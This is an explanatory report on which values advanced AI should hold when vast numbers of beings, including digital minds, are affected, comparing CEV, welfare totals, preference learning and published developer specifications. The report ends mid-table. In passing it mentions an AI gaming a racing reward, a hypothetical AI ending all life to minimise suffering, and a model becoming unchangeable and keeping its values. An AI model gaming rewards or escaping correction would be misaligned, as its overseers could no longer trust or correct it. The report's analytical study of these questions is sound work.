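# Comparing what advanced AI should value when vast numbers of beings are affected: aggregation and population ethics

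## What is being compared, and why the number of beings matters

A value specification, sometimes called an alignment target, is a statement or procedure that sets what designers build an AI system to value. It can be a single sentence ("make people happy"), a document of many pages, or a method for working out later what the system should value, such as asking what humanity would want after more thought. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed many specifications for advanced AI, meaning systems capable enough to shape what happens to the world as a whole. These proposals differ on whose interests count, how to combine the interests of many beings into one overall judgment, and whether a future is better for having more beings in it.

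AI companies already write documents of this kind for the models they sell. Carlsmith (2026), in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, minimally defines an AI constitution as a description of the values and behaviour that its authors intend an AI system to have. A phrase such as "human values" falls well short of this definition. Juggins (2025), in *How to specify an alignment target*, describes a path from a rough idea, through a detailed specification that the public can read and debate, to an encoding that a training process can use. When the AI company Anthropic trained an early assistant to be "helpful and harmless", it skipped the detailed specification. Crowd workers rated the model's answers for both qualities, and their ratings took the place of a definition. Proposals are easiest to compare as detailed specifications, because they are then precise enough to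 contradict each other but still written in words.

### Two questions that people run together

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel 2020) divides the alignment problem into a technical part, how to make an AI reliably hold the values engineers give it, and a normative part, which values they should give it. An AI that learned to play a boat-racing game shows a technical failure. Its trainers rewarded it for points, and it went in circles collecting them without ever finishing the race. In a normative failure, the AI does exactly what its specification asks, but the specification is bad. Comparing value specifications addresses only the normative question.

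Gabriel doubts the "simple thesis" that engineers can solve the technical problem first and then load whatever values they like. Much of machine learning uses reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Utilitarianism has the same structure, because it tells people to produce the greatest happiness. A theory of rights does not, because rights forbid doing certain things to a person however large the gain elsewhere. Engineers may therefore find it easier to build an AI that adds up value and maximises the total than one that respects limits. That difference would come from the tools and would not be evidence that adding up is the correct way to value the future.

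An AI could learn a great deal from watching what people choose, but Gabriel points out that this would not settle the normative question, because somebody still has to decide whose choices it should learn from, and people can be wrong about what they ought to do. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's document on how its models should behave, makes a related point about capability: "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make". Gabriel thinks theorists should stop looking for the one true morality and instead seek a fair way for people who disagree to choose principles. Those people would still need to know what each option would do if they chose it.

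### Four terms

Welfare is how well a being's life or experience goes for that being, with zero as the neutral point. Suppose Ana, who likes her work and her friends, has a welfare of 60. Ben is lonely and often in pain, with just enough good days to leave him at 10. A life of nothing but pain would be below zero.

An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than others. Two worlds could be the same for every person and animal, except that one also contains a beautiful, lifeless canyon that nobody will ever see. An axiology on which only welfare matters ranks these worlds equally, while one that gives nature value of its own ranks the world with the canyon higher.

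Aggregation means combining many individuals' welfare or wishes into one ranking of outcomes. If Ana's welfare is 60 and Ben's is 10, their total is 70. A policy that brings both to 30 would lower the total to 60 but raise Ben's welfare by 20. The policy is therefore worse under a rule that adds welfare, but better under one that gives priority to the worst off.

A population axiology also ranks outcomes that contain different numbers of beings. Imagine a couple, each with a welfare level of 60, who could have a child. With the child, the parents would be at 55 each and the child at 20. Total welfare would rise from 120 to 130, but the average would drop from 60 to about 43. On a third view, the parents would lose 5 points each, while a child who never exists loses nothing. All three views have serious defenders, though the disagreement matters little in a family of three.

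### Supposing that a proposal succeeds

The basic method for examining a value specification is to assume that the engineers succeed completely, so that the AI understands the specification, holds exactly those values and has the power to act on them. One then asks which outcomes the AI could bring about, which ones it would, and what those would be like for everyone affected. Some writers on AI safety call this alignment target analysis.

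In a toy example, an AI's only specified value is to minimise suffering. With enough power, it does best by painlessly ending all life that can suffer, since that brings suffering to zero and keeps it there. The AI is doing what its engineers asked for. The flaw is in the specification, so it is visible before anyone writes code.

The method is much better at finding faults in a proposal than at showing that there are none. One terrible consequence is enough to reject a proposal, but if critics find none, they may just not have looked hard enough. A critic can also show that a specification is dangerous without offering a better one or having a settled opinion on what a good one would be like. The method cannot catch technical failures, where the AI ends up with values that nobody chose.

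Advocates of this work want it done early, and their first example is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a prominent proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had reflected further. For years, nobody noticed that the bargaining rules in one version of CEV give extra influence to people who want to hurt others. They argue that if such a serious flaw can go unnoticed in a well-known proposal, less familiar proposals deserve little trust.

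The advocates doubt that the obvious plan, building an obedient AI first and using it to hold back rival projects, would leave much time to think about what an AI should value. A coalition of governments in charge of such an AI might fear an election or its own collapse, and a majority of voters that saw its support shrinking might want to act while it still could. Either group might launch an AI with whatever specification looked best at the time. Having cleverer people on the job would not be enough either, since someone who is brilliant at making an AI hold a given set of values may have no special talent for seeing what is wrong with those values.

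To help people get "what we want", an AI assistant needs some account of who "we" are and how to settle our disagreements, and that account is already a good part of a value specification. If anything, more capable assistants make this problem worse, because they fill in more of the gaps on their own. Juggins describes another way for a choice to become permanent by accident. A developer may intend to revise the specification with each new model, but eventually the developer's methods can no longer change one of the models, which then keeps the values it has at that point.

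Nobody can put a reliable probability on these scenarios. But a fair chance that one of them is roughly right is enough reason to start early, because looking for flaws on paper takes little effort and an AI that already runs the world may be impossible to recall.

The best reply is that developers are not trying to build this. In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, Herd (2025) argues that researchers should study the schemes developers are most likely to attempt, and that the most likely is an AI that is safe because it does what people tell it to. Current training also aims at predicting text, refusing harmful requests and solving hard problems, but Herd expects instruction-following to dominate as AI approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to do roughly any intellectual work that a person can. Instruction-following keeps humans in control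 and makes mistakes easier to correct. It also lets humans order the system to be honest and to help with the remaining safety problems.

OpenAI's stated policy supports Herd's view. The company writes that benefiting humanity is its own goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. The models should instead follow a chain of command, which ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI reasons that it would otherwise be adjudicating morality on a very broad scale. By contrast, Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution* that they generally prefer good values and judgment to strict rules, and that by helpfulness they do not mean "naive instruction-following". But they also want Claude, Anthropic's model, to put human oversight above its broader ethical principles for now, so people can still intervene under either company's approach.

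This reply is right about what developers need to get working first, but it gives less reason to think the choice of values can wait. Herd hopes that obedient systems will help build later ones that hold good values of their own, so someone will still have to decide which values are good. That question can arise even sooner, as in Gabriel's example of a person who instructs an AI to do what is best for everyone. A perfectly obedient system then has to work out who "everyone" is and what "best" means, or ask, and whoever answers is specifying values.

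### What changes with scale

Most of the decisions that people give to AI today don't change the number of beings affected. A clinic that uses an AI to plan its appointments has forty patients whichever timetable it picks. Ranking the timetables by total welfare gives the same order as ranking them by average welfare, because the average is always the total divided by forty. The two rankings can differ only when the number of beings changes, as it did for the couple and their child.

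Digital minds would make *n* very easy to change. A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer, can be copied, and may have welfare. Whether any existing system is one remains an open question, and Askell and Carlsmith say they are uncertain whether Claude has some kind of consciousness or moral status. If such minds are possible, the pace of human generations would not limit their number. The human population took about two centuries to grow from one billion to eight. One program that doubles forty times becomes more than a trillion (2⁴⁰ is about 1.1 × 10¹²), and hardware and electricity limit how fast that happens.

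An AI that controlled a large share of the world's energy and computers would therefore be deciding how many beings there will be, whether or not its designers had thought about it. The same power supply might run a huge number of minds that each use little power or far fewer that each use a lot, or it might go to humans and run no digital minds at all. The AI's specification would thus determine the population, which the clinic's specification takes as given.

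Small errors about each being add up as the number of beings grows. Suppose a designer overestimates the welfare of each digital mind by one point. This hardly matters if there is only one such mind, but with a trillion of them, the total welfare is off by a trillion points, which equals the combined welfare of 10 billion people at 100 points each. Mistakes about standing, meaning whose interests the specification counts, can do even more damage. Gabriel asks whether an AI should answer only to people now alive, or also to the unborn and to sentient nonhuman creatures. The answer will barely change the clinic's timetable, but it may determine most of what an AI does when it divides up a planet's resources.

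Specifications based on what people want, rather than on their welfare, have the same problem. A procedure that consults everyone needs a list of whom to consult, and an AI that can create minds can add to that list.

### Four outcomes to test proposals on

This report applies every proposal to the same four imagined outcomes. The AI can reach any of them with the same resources, so none is better simply because it starts from a richer world.

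| Outcome | Humans | Digital minds |
|---|---|---|
| H | 10 billion at welfare 80 | none |
| M | 10 billion at welfare 70 | 1 trillion at welfare 20 |
| Z | none | 10¹⁵ (a million billion) at welfare 1 |
| S | none | 10¹³ (ten trillion) at welfare 90, and 10 billion at welfare −100 |

H is a world of humans who live very well. In M, the same humans live slightly less well, by 10 points each, and there are also a hundred digital minds for every human, with modest lives that are clearly good for them. Z has an enormous population whose lives are barely better than neutral. In S, nearly everyone has a better life than the humans in H, but about one mind in a thousand is in a terrible state, and there are as many of these minds as there are humans in H.

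The 10 billion humans alive when the AI makes its choice have died in Z and S, but live on in H and M. This difference matters enormously under some theories, but only through its effect on the sums under others. The figures cover welfare from the moment of choice onwards, so they include the whole life of any digital mind created afterwards. They leave out whatever the humans in Z and S went through in dying.

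The numbers are invented, and they are far apart so that different theories will give visibly different answers. Nobody knows how many digital minds a given amount of energy could support, or whether a digital mind could have a welfare of 20, or any welfare at all. Real populations are also not made up of blocks of equally well-off people. Using these figures also requires the large assumption that one scale can measure both human and digital lives.

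## Writing out each proposal so that it can be compared

Proposals for an AI's values can be hard to compare because one may be a formula, another a procedure for consulting people and another a long document. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, offers a form that fits all of them. Anyone who wants an AI to act on the combined views of many individuals has to make three decisions: who or what belongs to the group (standing), how to find out what each member values (measurement), and how to turn the results into the one view that guides the AI (aggregation).

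Baum uses "standing" to mean having one's ethical views counted. A cow has no ethical views, but it can suffer, and a specification could still count its suffering. It therefore helps to ask of every proposal both whose ethical views count and whose welfare counts.

### Why asking society does not avoid the decisions

An AI company might prefer to keep its own moral opinions out of its product and have the AI follow society's. Baum finds three reasons people give for this: letting people have a say in decisions that affect them seems fair, engineers are spared from doing moral philosophy, and a crowd may be wiser than any one designer.

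Having an AI follow society's views does not spare engineers from making moral choices, because society has no single combined view for the AI to look up. The result depends on whom one asks, how one asks them and how one combines their answers. The AI cannot settle these choices by asking people, because someone must first choose whom it asks. American women, for example, gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. The appeal to a wise crowd assumes some standard by which the crowd's answers are better. If the crowd supplies that standard, the argument is circular, and if the designers supply it, they have chosen a moral view themselves. Fairness holds up best of the three reasons for following society, but Baum thinks that doing so only reduces how much the designers impose on everyone else.

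Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses. The rates ranged from −6%, at which later gains are worth more than present ones, to infinity, at which later gains are worth nothing. Much of this spread seems to come from how the researchers measured the rates. An AI in charge of the world might therefore devote everything to people now alive or make them sacrifice a great deal for the distant future, depending on which method its designers picked.

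Aggregation can go wrong even in a chatbot. Microsoft's Tay learned from whoever talked to it, as often as they liked, and a vocal minority taught it obscenities. Counting each person once might have worked better. But if AIs have standing, someone could create a million votes by copying an AI a million times. Designers would then have to deny AIs a vote or let the copies outvote everyone else.

Copying causes the same problem for an AI that ignores opinions and adds up welfare. Baum concludes that the three decisions can matter more than whether designers follow society's views or build in a moral theory themselves.

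### Maximising total welfare

Under the shortest proposal, the AI makes the sum of welfare as large as possible. The sum usually includes every sentient being, meaning every being that can have good or bad experiences, including any the AI might create. Z scores 10¹⁵, S about 9 × 10¹⁴, M about 2 × 10¹³ and H 8 × 10¹¹, so the AI brings about Z.

Suppose the designers count only the humans alive when the AI chooses, and change nothing else. H still scores 8 × 10¹¹, M drops to 7 × 10¹¹, and Z and S score zero because all those humans are dead in both. The AI now brings about H, which previously ranked last. An instruction to "maximise total welfare" is therefore incomplete unless the designers also specify whose welfare counts.

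Each proposal also needs an account of what welfare is. Gabriel notes that some philosophers identify it with pleasant experience and others with getting what one wants, while the most widespread accounts list several goods, such as health, education, friendship and self-respect. A digital mind might have high welfare on one of these accounts and almost none on another.

### Learning from what people prefer

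Designers can have the AI infer what people want from what they do, rather than give it a written theory. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system observes behaviour and works backwards to a reward that the behaviour would maximise. The people in the data have standing, and their choices are used to measure what they want. Aggregation needs a separate rule, since some people in the data will want opposite things.

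The inference is unreliable because many different rewards fit the same behaviour. A woman who walks to work may enjoy walking, be short of money or hate buses. To choose between these explanations, the AI needs assumptions about how rational people are, and Gabriel points out that those assumptions are controversial. The AI can also learn little from behaviour about situations that people rarely face, such as emergencies. Nobody has ever had to choose between H and M, so there is no behaviour to learn from.

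Gabriel's more serious objection is that preferences may not deserve the authority this approach gives them. People want things that harm them, through ignorance or addiction. They also want to control how others live, and sometimes to see them fail. Their preferences adapt to their circumstances, too. The economist Amartya Sen observed that someone with few opportunities may learn to hope for little. An AI that satisfied only those wishes would leave that person deprived. Digital minds would make this problem worse, because a designer could build them to want almost nothing, or to want to serve.

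Designers could correct for ignorance by using the preferences that people would have if they were informed and reasoned well. Gabriel, drawing on David Hume, replies that a well-informed and perfectly logical person can still have cruel aims. An AI aligned with people's interests instead would not help them harm themselves, but it might help them harm others, since stealing can be in someone's interest. It would still need principles for trading off one person's interests against another's.

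### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) is the most ambitious attempt to correct people's preferences. It starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is actually in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, and someone who wants to help Fred should care about his volition.

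CEV applies this to humanity. The AI would model people's minds, improve the models without changing the people themselves, and work out what the improved versions would want. *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, lists three kinds of improvement: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and better self-understanding and self-control. Yudkowsky also wants the AI to model how people would influence one another as they developed, because he thinks being around others can make people nicer.

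The AI then acts where the extrapolated wishes agree. It considers how strong and clear a preference is as well as how many people hold it, so a weak, confused preference held by 60% of people could lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. Preventing something takes less agreement than bringing something about. Where people's wishes differ widely, the AI leaves the options open. CEV's aggregation rule was unsettled from the beginning, because while writing the proposal Yudkowsky came to doubt that these rules belonged in the starting procedure. He thought they might make it too hard for people to replace that procedure with a better one.

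Standing is much more definite, and goes to the humans alive today. Yudkowsky says he values the "trillions or quadrillions or octillions" of lives that may come later, but neither they nor animals get a say at the start. He lets the extrapolated majority decide whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees in a later round, much as men decided whether women could vote.

Yudkowsky describes how this could go wrong for digital minds. If only 20% of people turn out to be kind even after extrapolation, the other 80% might approve a rule that lets anyone with enough computing power create "innocent sentients" and torture them, since nobody with a vote would be a victim. He calls this "a real possibility" but refuses to have programmers forbid it in advance, because he thinks programmers who dictate the result have taken over the world. He would let them appoint a "Last Judge", who looks at the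 outcome and can only approve it or stop it. In a passage that Baum quotes, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) raises a similar worry that large parts of humanity may have "base or evil preferences".

A later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, suggests giving the veto to the extrapolated wishes of those who contributed to the project. If they reject the result, the AI tries again without the parts of people's volitions that would, given unchecked power, ignore everyone else's welfare. This would protect digital minds better, but only if the contributors turn out to care about them. The article also advises against making CEV the goal of anyone's first advanced AI, because it is so hard to get right.

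More reflection may not lead to better values. Baum gives the example of the philosopher David Benatar, who concluded after careful thought that it is wrong to have children, which implies that humanity should die out. Few people hold that view before they study philosophy. The designers' choice of how far to extrapolate could therefore decide whether there are any future generations, though one example does not show that reflection usually makes people's values worse.

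### Extending CEV to animals and digital minds

Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, proposes Sentientist CEV (SCEV), which extrapolates the wishes of all sentient beings. The argument has six steps:

1. Designers must decide who has standing, because, as Baum argues, they cannot leave that to the AI.
2. CEV gives standing only to humans alive now. The interests of animals and digital minds then count only as far as those humans, after reflection, care about them.
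3. If ordinary CEV were available, it would be wrong to extrapolate only the AI company's chief executive, or only men. They might come to care equally about everyone else, but the risk that they would not is too great.
4. Sentient non-humans matter morally too, so the same risk counts against excluding them.
5. For non-humans the risk is greater. People care less about beings unlike themselves, and digital minds are easier to harm in vast numbers.
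6. The harm could exceed all the suffering in Earth's history, so even a modest chance of it weighs heavily.

Designers who could build either version would therefore have a very strong moral reason to prefer SCEV.

Moret's main evidence for the fifth step is factory farming, in which humans inflict immense suffering for the sake of taste. Digital minds would be even more vulnerable because they are easy to copy, a miserable population of them could continue without anyone maintaining it, and an observer might not be able to tell that they were suffering. For the sixth step, Moret imagines an AI that spreads wild animals to other planets, runs detailed simulations of history, or contains subprograms that can themselves feel pain. All of these scenarios are speculative, but factory farming already exists and makes it hard to deny that people can neglect other species on a huge scale.

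SCEV includes any being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient, but only once it exists. If the AI instead tried to satisfy everyone who would exist after its action, it could create huge numbers of minds with very simple wishes and ignore everybody else. Under Moret's rule, those who already have a say decide which minds come next, knowing that the newcomers will have a say too.

This stops the AI from choosing its own electorate, but a group within the electorate could still want to add millions of minds that agree with it. Moret expects extrapolated minds to be wise enough not to let simple-minded newcomers take control, but this is less convincing when the newcomers would be the group's allies.

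Outcome S shows another gap in SCEV. The proposal includes the victims' wishes, but whether that helps them depends on how the AI aggregates everyone's wishes. Moret argues that victims of extreme suffering would oppose it so strongly that the AI would almost certainly stop it. In S, however, the victims are only about one mind in a thousand. Their wishes would prevail if the AI gave great weight to intensity, but they might not if it counted every mind equally, or if ending the suffering required large sacrifices from the majority.

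#### Would humans speak for them anyway?

The standard reply is that CEV already covers animals and digital minds if it ought to. If people would care about them after learning more and thinking longer, their extrapolated wishes will include that concern. Otherwise, the designers may have been wrong to insist on including them, and giving animals a say from the start would have made that mistake permanent. Moret reports a similar argument from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who holds that human preferences already include the well-being of animals, and that it is hard to justify building an AI that gives animals more weight than humans do.

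Arbital adds that extrapolated animals might have very strange wishes and could outvote humans. Moret admits that nobody knows what an extrapolated squirrel would want, but thinks that any danger from this is much smaller than the danger of leaving squirrels out.

The standard reply would also justify extrapolating only the chief executive's wishes, since those extrapolated wishes would favor including everyone else if that were right. Arbital concedes this and relies more on fairness between people. Most humans did not agree to share power with animals, and those who care about animals can use their own share of influence to protect them. Few people would gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligent AI could provide for everyone, so even a small group with strong objections should be enough to prevent it.

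That is a reasonable basis for a political settlement, but it does not show that animals or digital minds matter less. Arbital also gives a say to young children and to remote tribes that have never heard of AI, though neither can bargain. It does so partly because they will live in the future that the AI creates, as will many animals and digital minds. A commenter added that a settlement meant to prevent conflict would have to give researchers, investors and regulators more than an equal share, because they have the most power to resist. The hope that a small group could protect everyone also fails if the majority has a lot to gain, as it might from the labour of digital minds.

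Moret therefore has the better argument about standing, but that does not settle which version to build. An AI designed to care about digital minds might create enormous numbers of them and then misjudge their suffering. If a technical error reversed the AI's goal, the outcome would be worse the more accurately the goal had captured what matters. Pushing for SCEV could also provoke a backlash that left non-humans worse off. Moret raises all three problems and leaves the practical choice open.

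### Principles that people could accept

Gabriel prefers to align AI with moral principles that people choose fairly. These principles can combine several of the approaches above. For instance, an AI might follow its user's instructions unless doing so would harm someone. The principles can also protect animals, future people and nature without anyone having to work out how they would vote. Gabriel considers three fair ways to choose the principles.

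One approach is to look for principles that people already share, with human rights as the leading example. African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions all offer support for them, though for different reasons. Rights against harm have the widest support but leave many choices open. A right not to be killed would stop an AI from killing the humans to reach Z or S, but would not help it choose between H and M. Rights to food, education or health care give an AI more goals to pursue, but fewer people accept them. Agreement can also be shallow. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics that found convergence on principles such as fairness and privacy, but substantial disagreement about what they meant.

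Another way is John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing who they will be. Gabriel thinks these people would want AI to be safe, would probably want humans to keep some control, and might require AI to bring the greatest benefit to the worst off. His choosers know that they are people with lives to lead. They might choose different principles if they could turn out to be digital minds, or never exist at all.

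People could also discuss the options and vote, which would give the result a legitimacy that a thought experiment cannot provide. But someone would first have to decide whether individuals or states get the votes, and who represents those who cannot take part. All three methods therefore require a decision about standing before anyone can use them.

### What developers have published

Anthropic's constitution for Claude directly addresses one part of standing. The company admits its uncertainty about Claude and writes that if Claude has something like satisfaction, curiosity or discomfort, "these experiences matter to us" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). This statement of what Anthropic cares about gives Claude's possible welfare some weight, but it doesn't specify how Claude should weigh a trillion other digital minds, or whether Claude should want more of them to exist.

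Askell and Carlsmith wrote most of the constitution, and several Claude models contributed to it. Baum would describe this as a predetermined ethical view, in which whoever decides what goes in has standing, meaning a say. The models' contributions are at least a small step towards consulting the AI itself. The constitution generally favors judgment over strict rules, so it leaves aggregation mainly to Claude's judgment. This makes it flexible, but also makes it hard to predict from the text how an AI with these values would rank H, M, Z and S.

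OpenAI's Model Spec fits the template differently. Its chain of command gives a say to OpenAI, developers and users, measures what they want by their instructions, and resolves conflicts by rank, without adding anything up. This works well when two people give an assistant incompatible instructions. But a ranking of instructions cannot by itself determine how much the AI should care about beings who give none, which in Z and S means everyone who will be alive afterwards.

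The table puts the candidates into Baum's three categories. The last column lists what someone would have to add to each candidate before it could rank the four outcomes.

| Candidate | Standing | Measurement | Aggregation | Blanks to fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise total welfare | Every sentient being, including any the AI creates | Welfare | Addition | Which beings are sentient; what welfare is; one scale for humans and digital minds |
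| Learn from preferences | People in the data | Their choices | Needs a separate rule | Whose data to use; how to combine people; what to infer about choices nobody has faced |
| CEV | Humans alive now | Wishes after extrapolation | Agreement, allowing for strength and clarity | How far to extrapolate; the final combining rule; whether others gain a say later |
| SCEV | Every being that may be sentient, once it exists | Wishes after extrapolation | Agreement, as in CEV | How much weight each being gets; how to count copies |
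| Fairly chosen principles | Those who choose, plus anyone the principles protect | Shared beliefs, hypothetical choices or votes | Consensus, choice behind a veil or voting | Whether digital minds take part; whether adding beings is good |
| Anthropic's constitution | Its authors have a say; Claude's possible welfare matters to Anthropic | Uncertain for Claude's welfare | Mainly judgment | How much digital minds weigh against humans; how judgment would apply to population size |
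| OpenAI's Model Spec | OpenAI, developers and users have a say | Their instructions | Rank in the chain of command | How to treat beings who give no instructions; who may decide on population size |

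## Deciding whose welfare counts and putting it on one scale

To add up welfare, an AI needs a list of the beings whose welfare counts, a zero point between good lives and bad ones, and a unit that means the same for every being on the list. The figures for H, M, Z and S depend on assumptions about all three. For real minds, designers would have to supply them.

Even listing the beings whose welfare counts is hard. A data centre that runs one program for a million users might contain a million minds, or one, or none. The kind of mind matters too. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) raises the possibility of digital minds with strong desires but few or no conscious experiences. Such a mind belongs on the list if welfare is getting what one wants, but not if welfare is pleasant experience.

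### Where zero lies

The zero point doesn't affect the ranking of outcomes when they all contain the same number of beings. If the clinic with forty patients takes one point off everyone's score, every timetable's total drops by forty and the ranking stays the same. When the number of beings varies, moving the zero point can change the ranking. Suppose the designers learn that they set zero too low, so that a life they scored at 1 is really neutral. Correcting this takes one point off every being's score, so the total drops more for outcomes with more beings.

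| Outcome | Total as given | Zero raised by 1 | Zero raised by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 8.0 × 10¹¹ | 7.9 × 10¹¹ | 7.8 × 10¹¹ |
| M | 2.07 × 10¹³ | 1.97 × 10¹³ | 1.87 × 10¹³ |
| Z | 10¹⁵ | 0 | −10¹⁵ |
| S | 8.99 × 10¹⁴ | 8.89 × 10¹⁴ | 8.79 × 10¹⁴ |

Correcting zero upward by one point leaves the best outcome with no value, and correcting it by two makes that outcome a catastrophe. A correction of just over a tenth of a point is enough to put S ahead of Z. The comparison between M and H is much less sensitive, because the digital minds in M start at 20, and M stays ahead until zero has moved by 19.9 points.

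*Information Invariance in Variable-Population Social-Choice Problems* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1999) shows that ranking populations of different sizes requires stronger assumptions about measurement than ranking a fixed population does. *Better than nothing* (Brown, 2023) explains that a total needs a ratio scale, which has a true zero. Weight in kilograms has one, since zero means no weight, but temperature in Celsius does not, since its zero is set by convention.

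Brown sees problems with three common definitions of a neutral life. On the first, a life is good if it is better for the person than never existing, but Brown doubts that anyone can compare how two worlds are for a person who doesn't exist in one of them. On the second, a life is good if it contains more good than bad. This is awkward for anyone who thinks a unit of pain matters twice as much as a unit of pleasure. On that view, a life with 12 units of pleasure and 8 of pain has a value of −4, while a life with 1 of pleasure and 2 of pain has a value of −3, so the life with more pleasure than pain is worse. The third definition sets zero at an empty life, such as a permanent coma, but some people think that a life without any pleasure is bad.

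The value of Z could depend on how these disputes are resolved. If each mind in Z has 12 units of pleasure and 11 of pain, its welfare is 1 when pleasure and pain count equally and −10 when pain counts double.

Surveys have not settled where zero welfare lies. *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (Dupret and Plant, 2026) collects eight survey results on a scale from 0 to 10, which range from 0.56 to 6.05 and average 2.82. Much of the spread came from the wording. In one British pilot survey, people put the point where life stops being worth living at 1.26, and the balance between satisfied and dissatisfied at 5.30. The zero point affects how much saving a life is worth. In Dupret and Plant's example, saving someone who would live another 30 years at 7 out of 10 is worth 60 points if zero is at 5, and 150 if it is at 2.

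The "neutral-level views" that Thornley describes subtract a constant from each life's welfare before summing, so that lives barely worth living no longer improve a population. The arithmetic is the same as moving the zero point, but on these views such a life can still be good for the mind that lives it without making the outcome better.

### How much welfare a digital mind could have

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined "utility monsters", beings who gain far more from any sacrifice than others lose by making it. An AI that maximised total welfare would sacrifice everyone to them. Derek Parfit found it hard to picture a life millions of times better than the best human life, but pointed out that a large enough population has a similar effect. In Z, for example, no mind has a welfare above 1, but their total welfare is more than a thousand times that of everyone in H.

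Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that digital minds could get far more welfare than humans from the same resources. They call such beings super-beneficiaries and list nine ways a digital mind could become one. It could be easier to copy than a human, be cheaper to keep alive, or think faster. It could feel good more of the time, or more intensely. Its wishes could be easier to satisfy, or stronger. It could also have more of the other things that make a life go well, such as knowledge and friendship, or be a size that yields more welfare for the resources it uses.

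The number of digital minds, the resources they need and the speed at which they think matter on almost any account of welfare. Digital minds can be copied quickly, start out fully grown, and need no housing or medicine. Shulman and Bostrom suppose that the energy one human needs for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, so the same energy would support 120 months of digital life instead of one month of human life. They also expect digital minds to think at least thousands of times faster than people, because computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire. A digital mind could then have thousands of years of experience in one calendar year.

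Running a mind twice as fast takes roughly twice the hardware, at least at first, so speeding up minds may produce no more life per computer than adding minds would. But the additional years go to someone who already exists. Speed therefore matters even on person-affecting views, on which adding happy lives is not an improvement.

Other items on the list depend on what welfare is. If it is pleasure, a designer could change a mind's hedonic skew, which is how much of the time it feels good. Hunger, boredom and tolerance limit human pleasures because evolution favoured reproduction over happiness, and a digital mind could do without them. Its hedonic range, which is how intense its feelings can get, might also exceed the human one. Shulman and Bostrom note that a few moments in a fire can deprive an animal of all its future offspring, while no single meal adds nearly as many. Evolution therefore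 favoured extreme pain more strongly than extreme pleasure. A designer could make pleasures as strong as the worst pains, but could also make the pains worse.

If welfare is getting what one wants, a designer could easily create it by building a mind whose only wish is that at least fourteen stars exist, since that wish is already satisfied. Very strong preferences are harder to make sense of. A person's choices show how much they want one thing compared with another, but multiplying the strength of all their wants by a thousand would leave every choice the same. Comparing the strength of preferences between minds therefore requires normalisation, which rescales different people's scores so that they can be added. Giving every mind equal weight keeps strong preferences from dominating, but a thermostat might then count as much as a person.

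On accounts of welfare that list several goods, digital minds could surpass humans in knowledge, achievement or friendship. The ninth item, mind scale, is about the size of minds. Minds of human size would produce the largest total welfare only by coincidence. The largest total comes from enormous numbers of tiny minds if welfare grows more slowly than the resources minds need as they get bigger, and from a few giant minds if it grows faster.

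Some of these nine are much more speculative than others, and hedonic range is the most speculative, but the argument doesn't need them all. If digital minds have welfare at all, cost alone could give them a large advantage. Rejecting utilitarianism doesn't remove the problem. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if every digital mind had the same right to a basic income as every human, the equal payment would soon be too small for a human to live on.

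### More welfare or higher moral status

A super-beneficiary has more at stake than a human. Shulman and Bostrom distinguish it from a "super-patient", whose interests count for more than a human's even when both have the same amount at stake. Suppose a doctor has one dose of painkiller, which would spare a human 10 points of pain and a super-beneficiary 100. It would spare a super-patient only 10, but each of those points counts ten times as much as a human's. In a sum, giving the dose to either the super-beneficiary or the super-patient adds 100.

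The reasons behind the two scores are very different. How much pain the drug would relieve is a fact about the patient, and the doctor could turn out to be wrong about it once we understand the patient's mind better. The tenfold weight is a moral judgment that measuring pain could not confirm.

The philosopher Shelly Kagan holds that moral status comes in degrees and depends on psychological capacities. If these capacities give humans higher status than mice, a machine with greater capacities might have higher status than humans. Other philosophers reply that humans have full moral status and that nothing can have more. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (*Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, 2025) find it "suspiciously self-serving" to set the threshold for the highest status just below ourselves.

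The opposite worry is that any such weights are arbitrary. Clatterbuck, in *Prioritizing animals of uncertain sentience*, sees no objective way to decide whether a human should count for twice as much as a shrimp, or ten times, or a hundred. Weights also imply that identical pains can differ in importance because of who feels them. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively propose that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever material they run on. They add that equal status does not require equal treatment. For example, a doctor may give a life-saving treatment to the younger of two patients because she has more to gain. By the same reasoning, equal status would not protect humans from losing out to super-beneficiaries.

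### Comparing welfare across kinds of mind

Welfare comparisons are shaky even among humans, who can answer questions about their lives. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025), economists recalculated more than 40,000 estimates from over 80 papers on well-being, allowing for people who use the answer scale slightly unevenly. The direction of an effect nearly always stayed the same, but the relative sizes of effects were unreliable, and adding up welfare depends on those sizes.

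Animals can't fill in surveys, so researchers infer their welfare from their traits. Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Range Estimates* covers eleven farmed species. An animal's welfare range is the difference between the best and worst states it can be in. The research group began with theories of what pleasure and pain evolved to do, such as helping animals learn or choose between options. It then searched the literature for over 100 traits connected with those functions and combined the evidence using several models. The results below set the human range at 1 and include a discount for the chance that the animal feels nothing.

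| Species | Middle estimate | Low estimate (5th percentile) | High estimate (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
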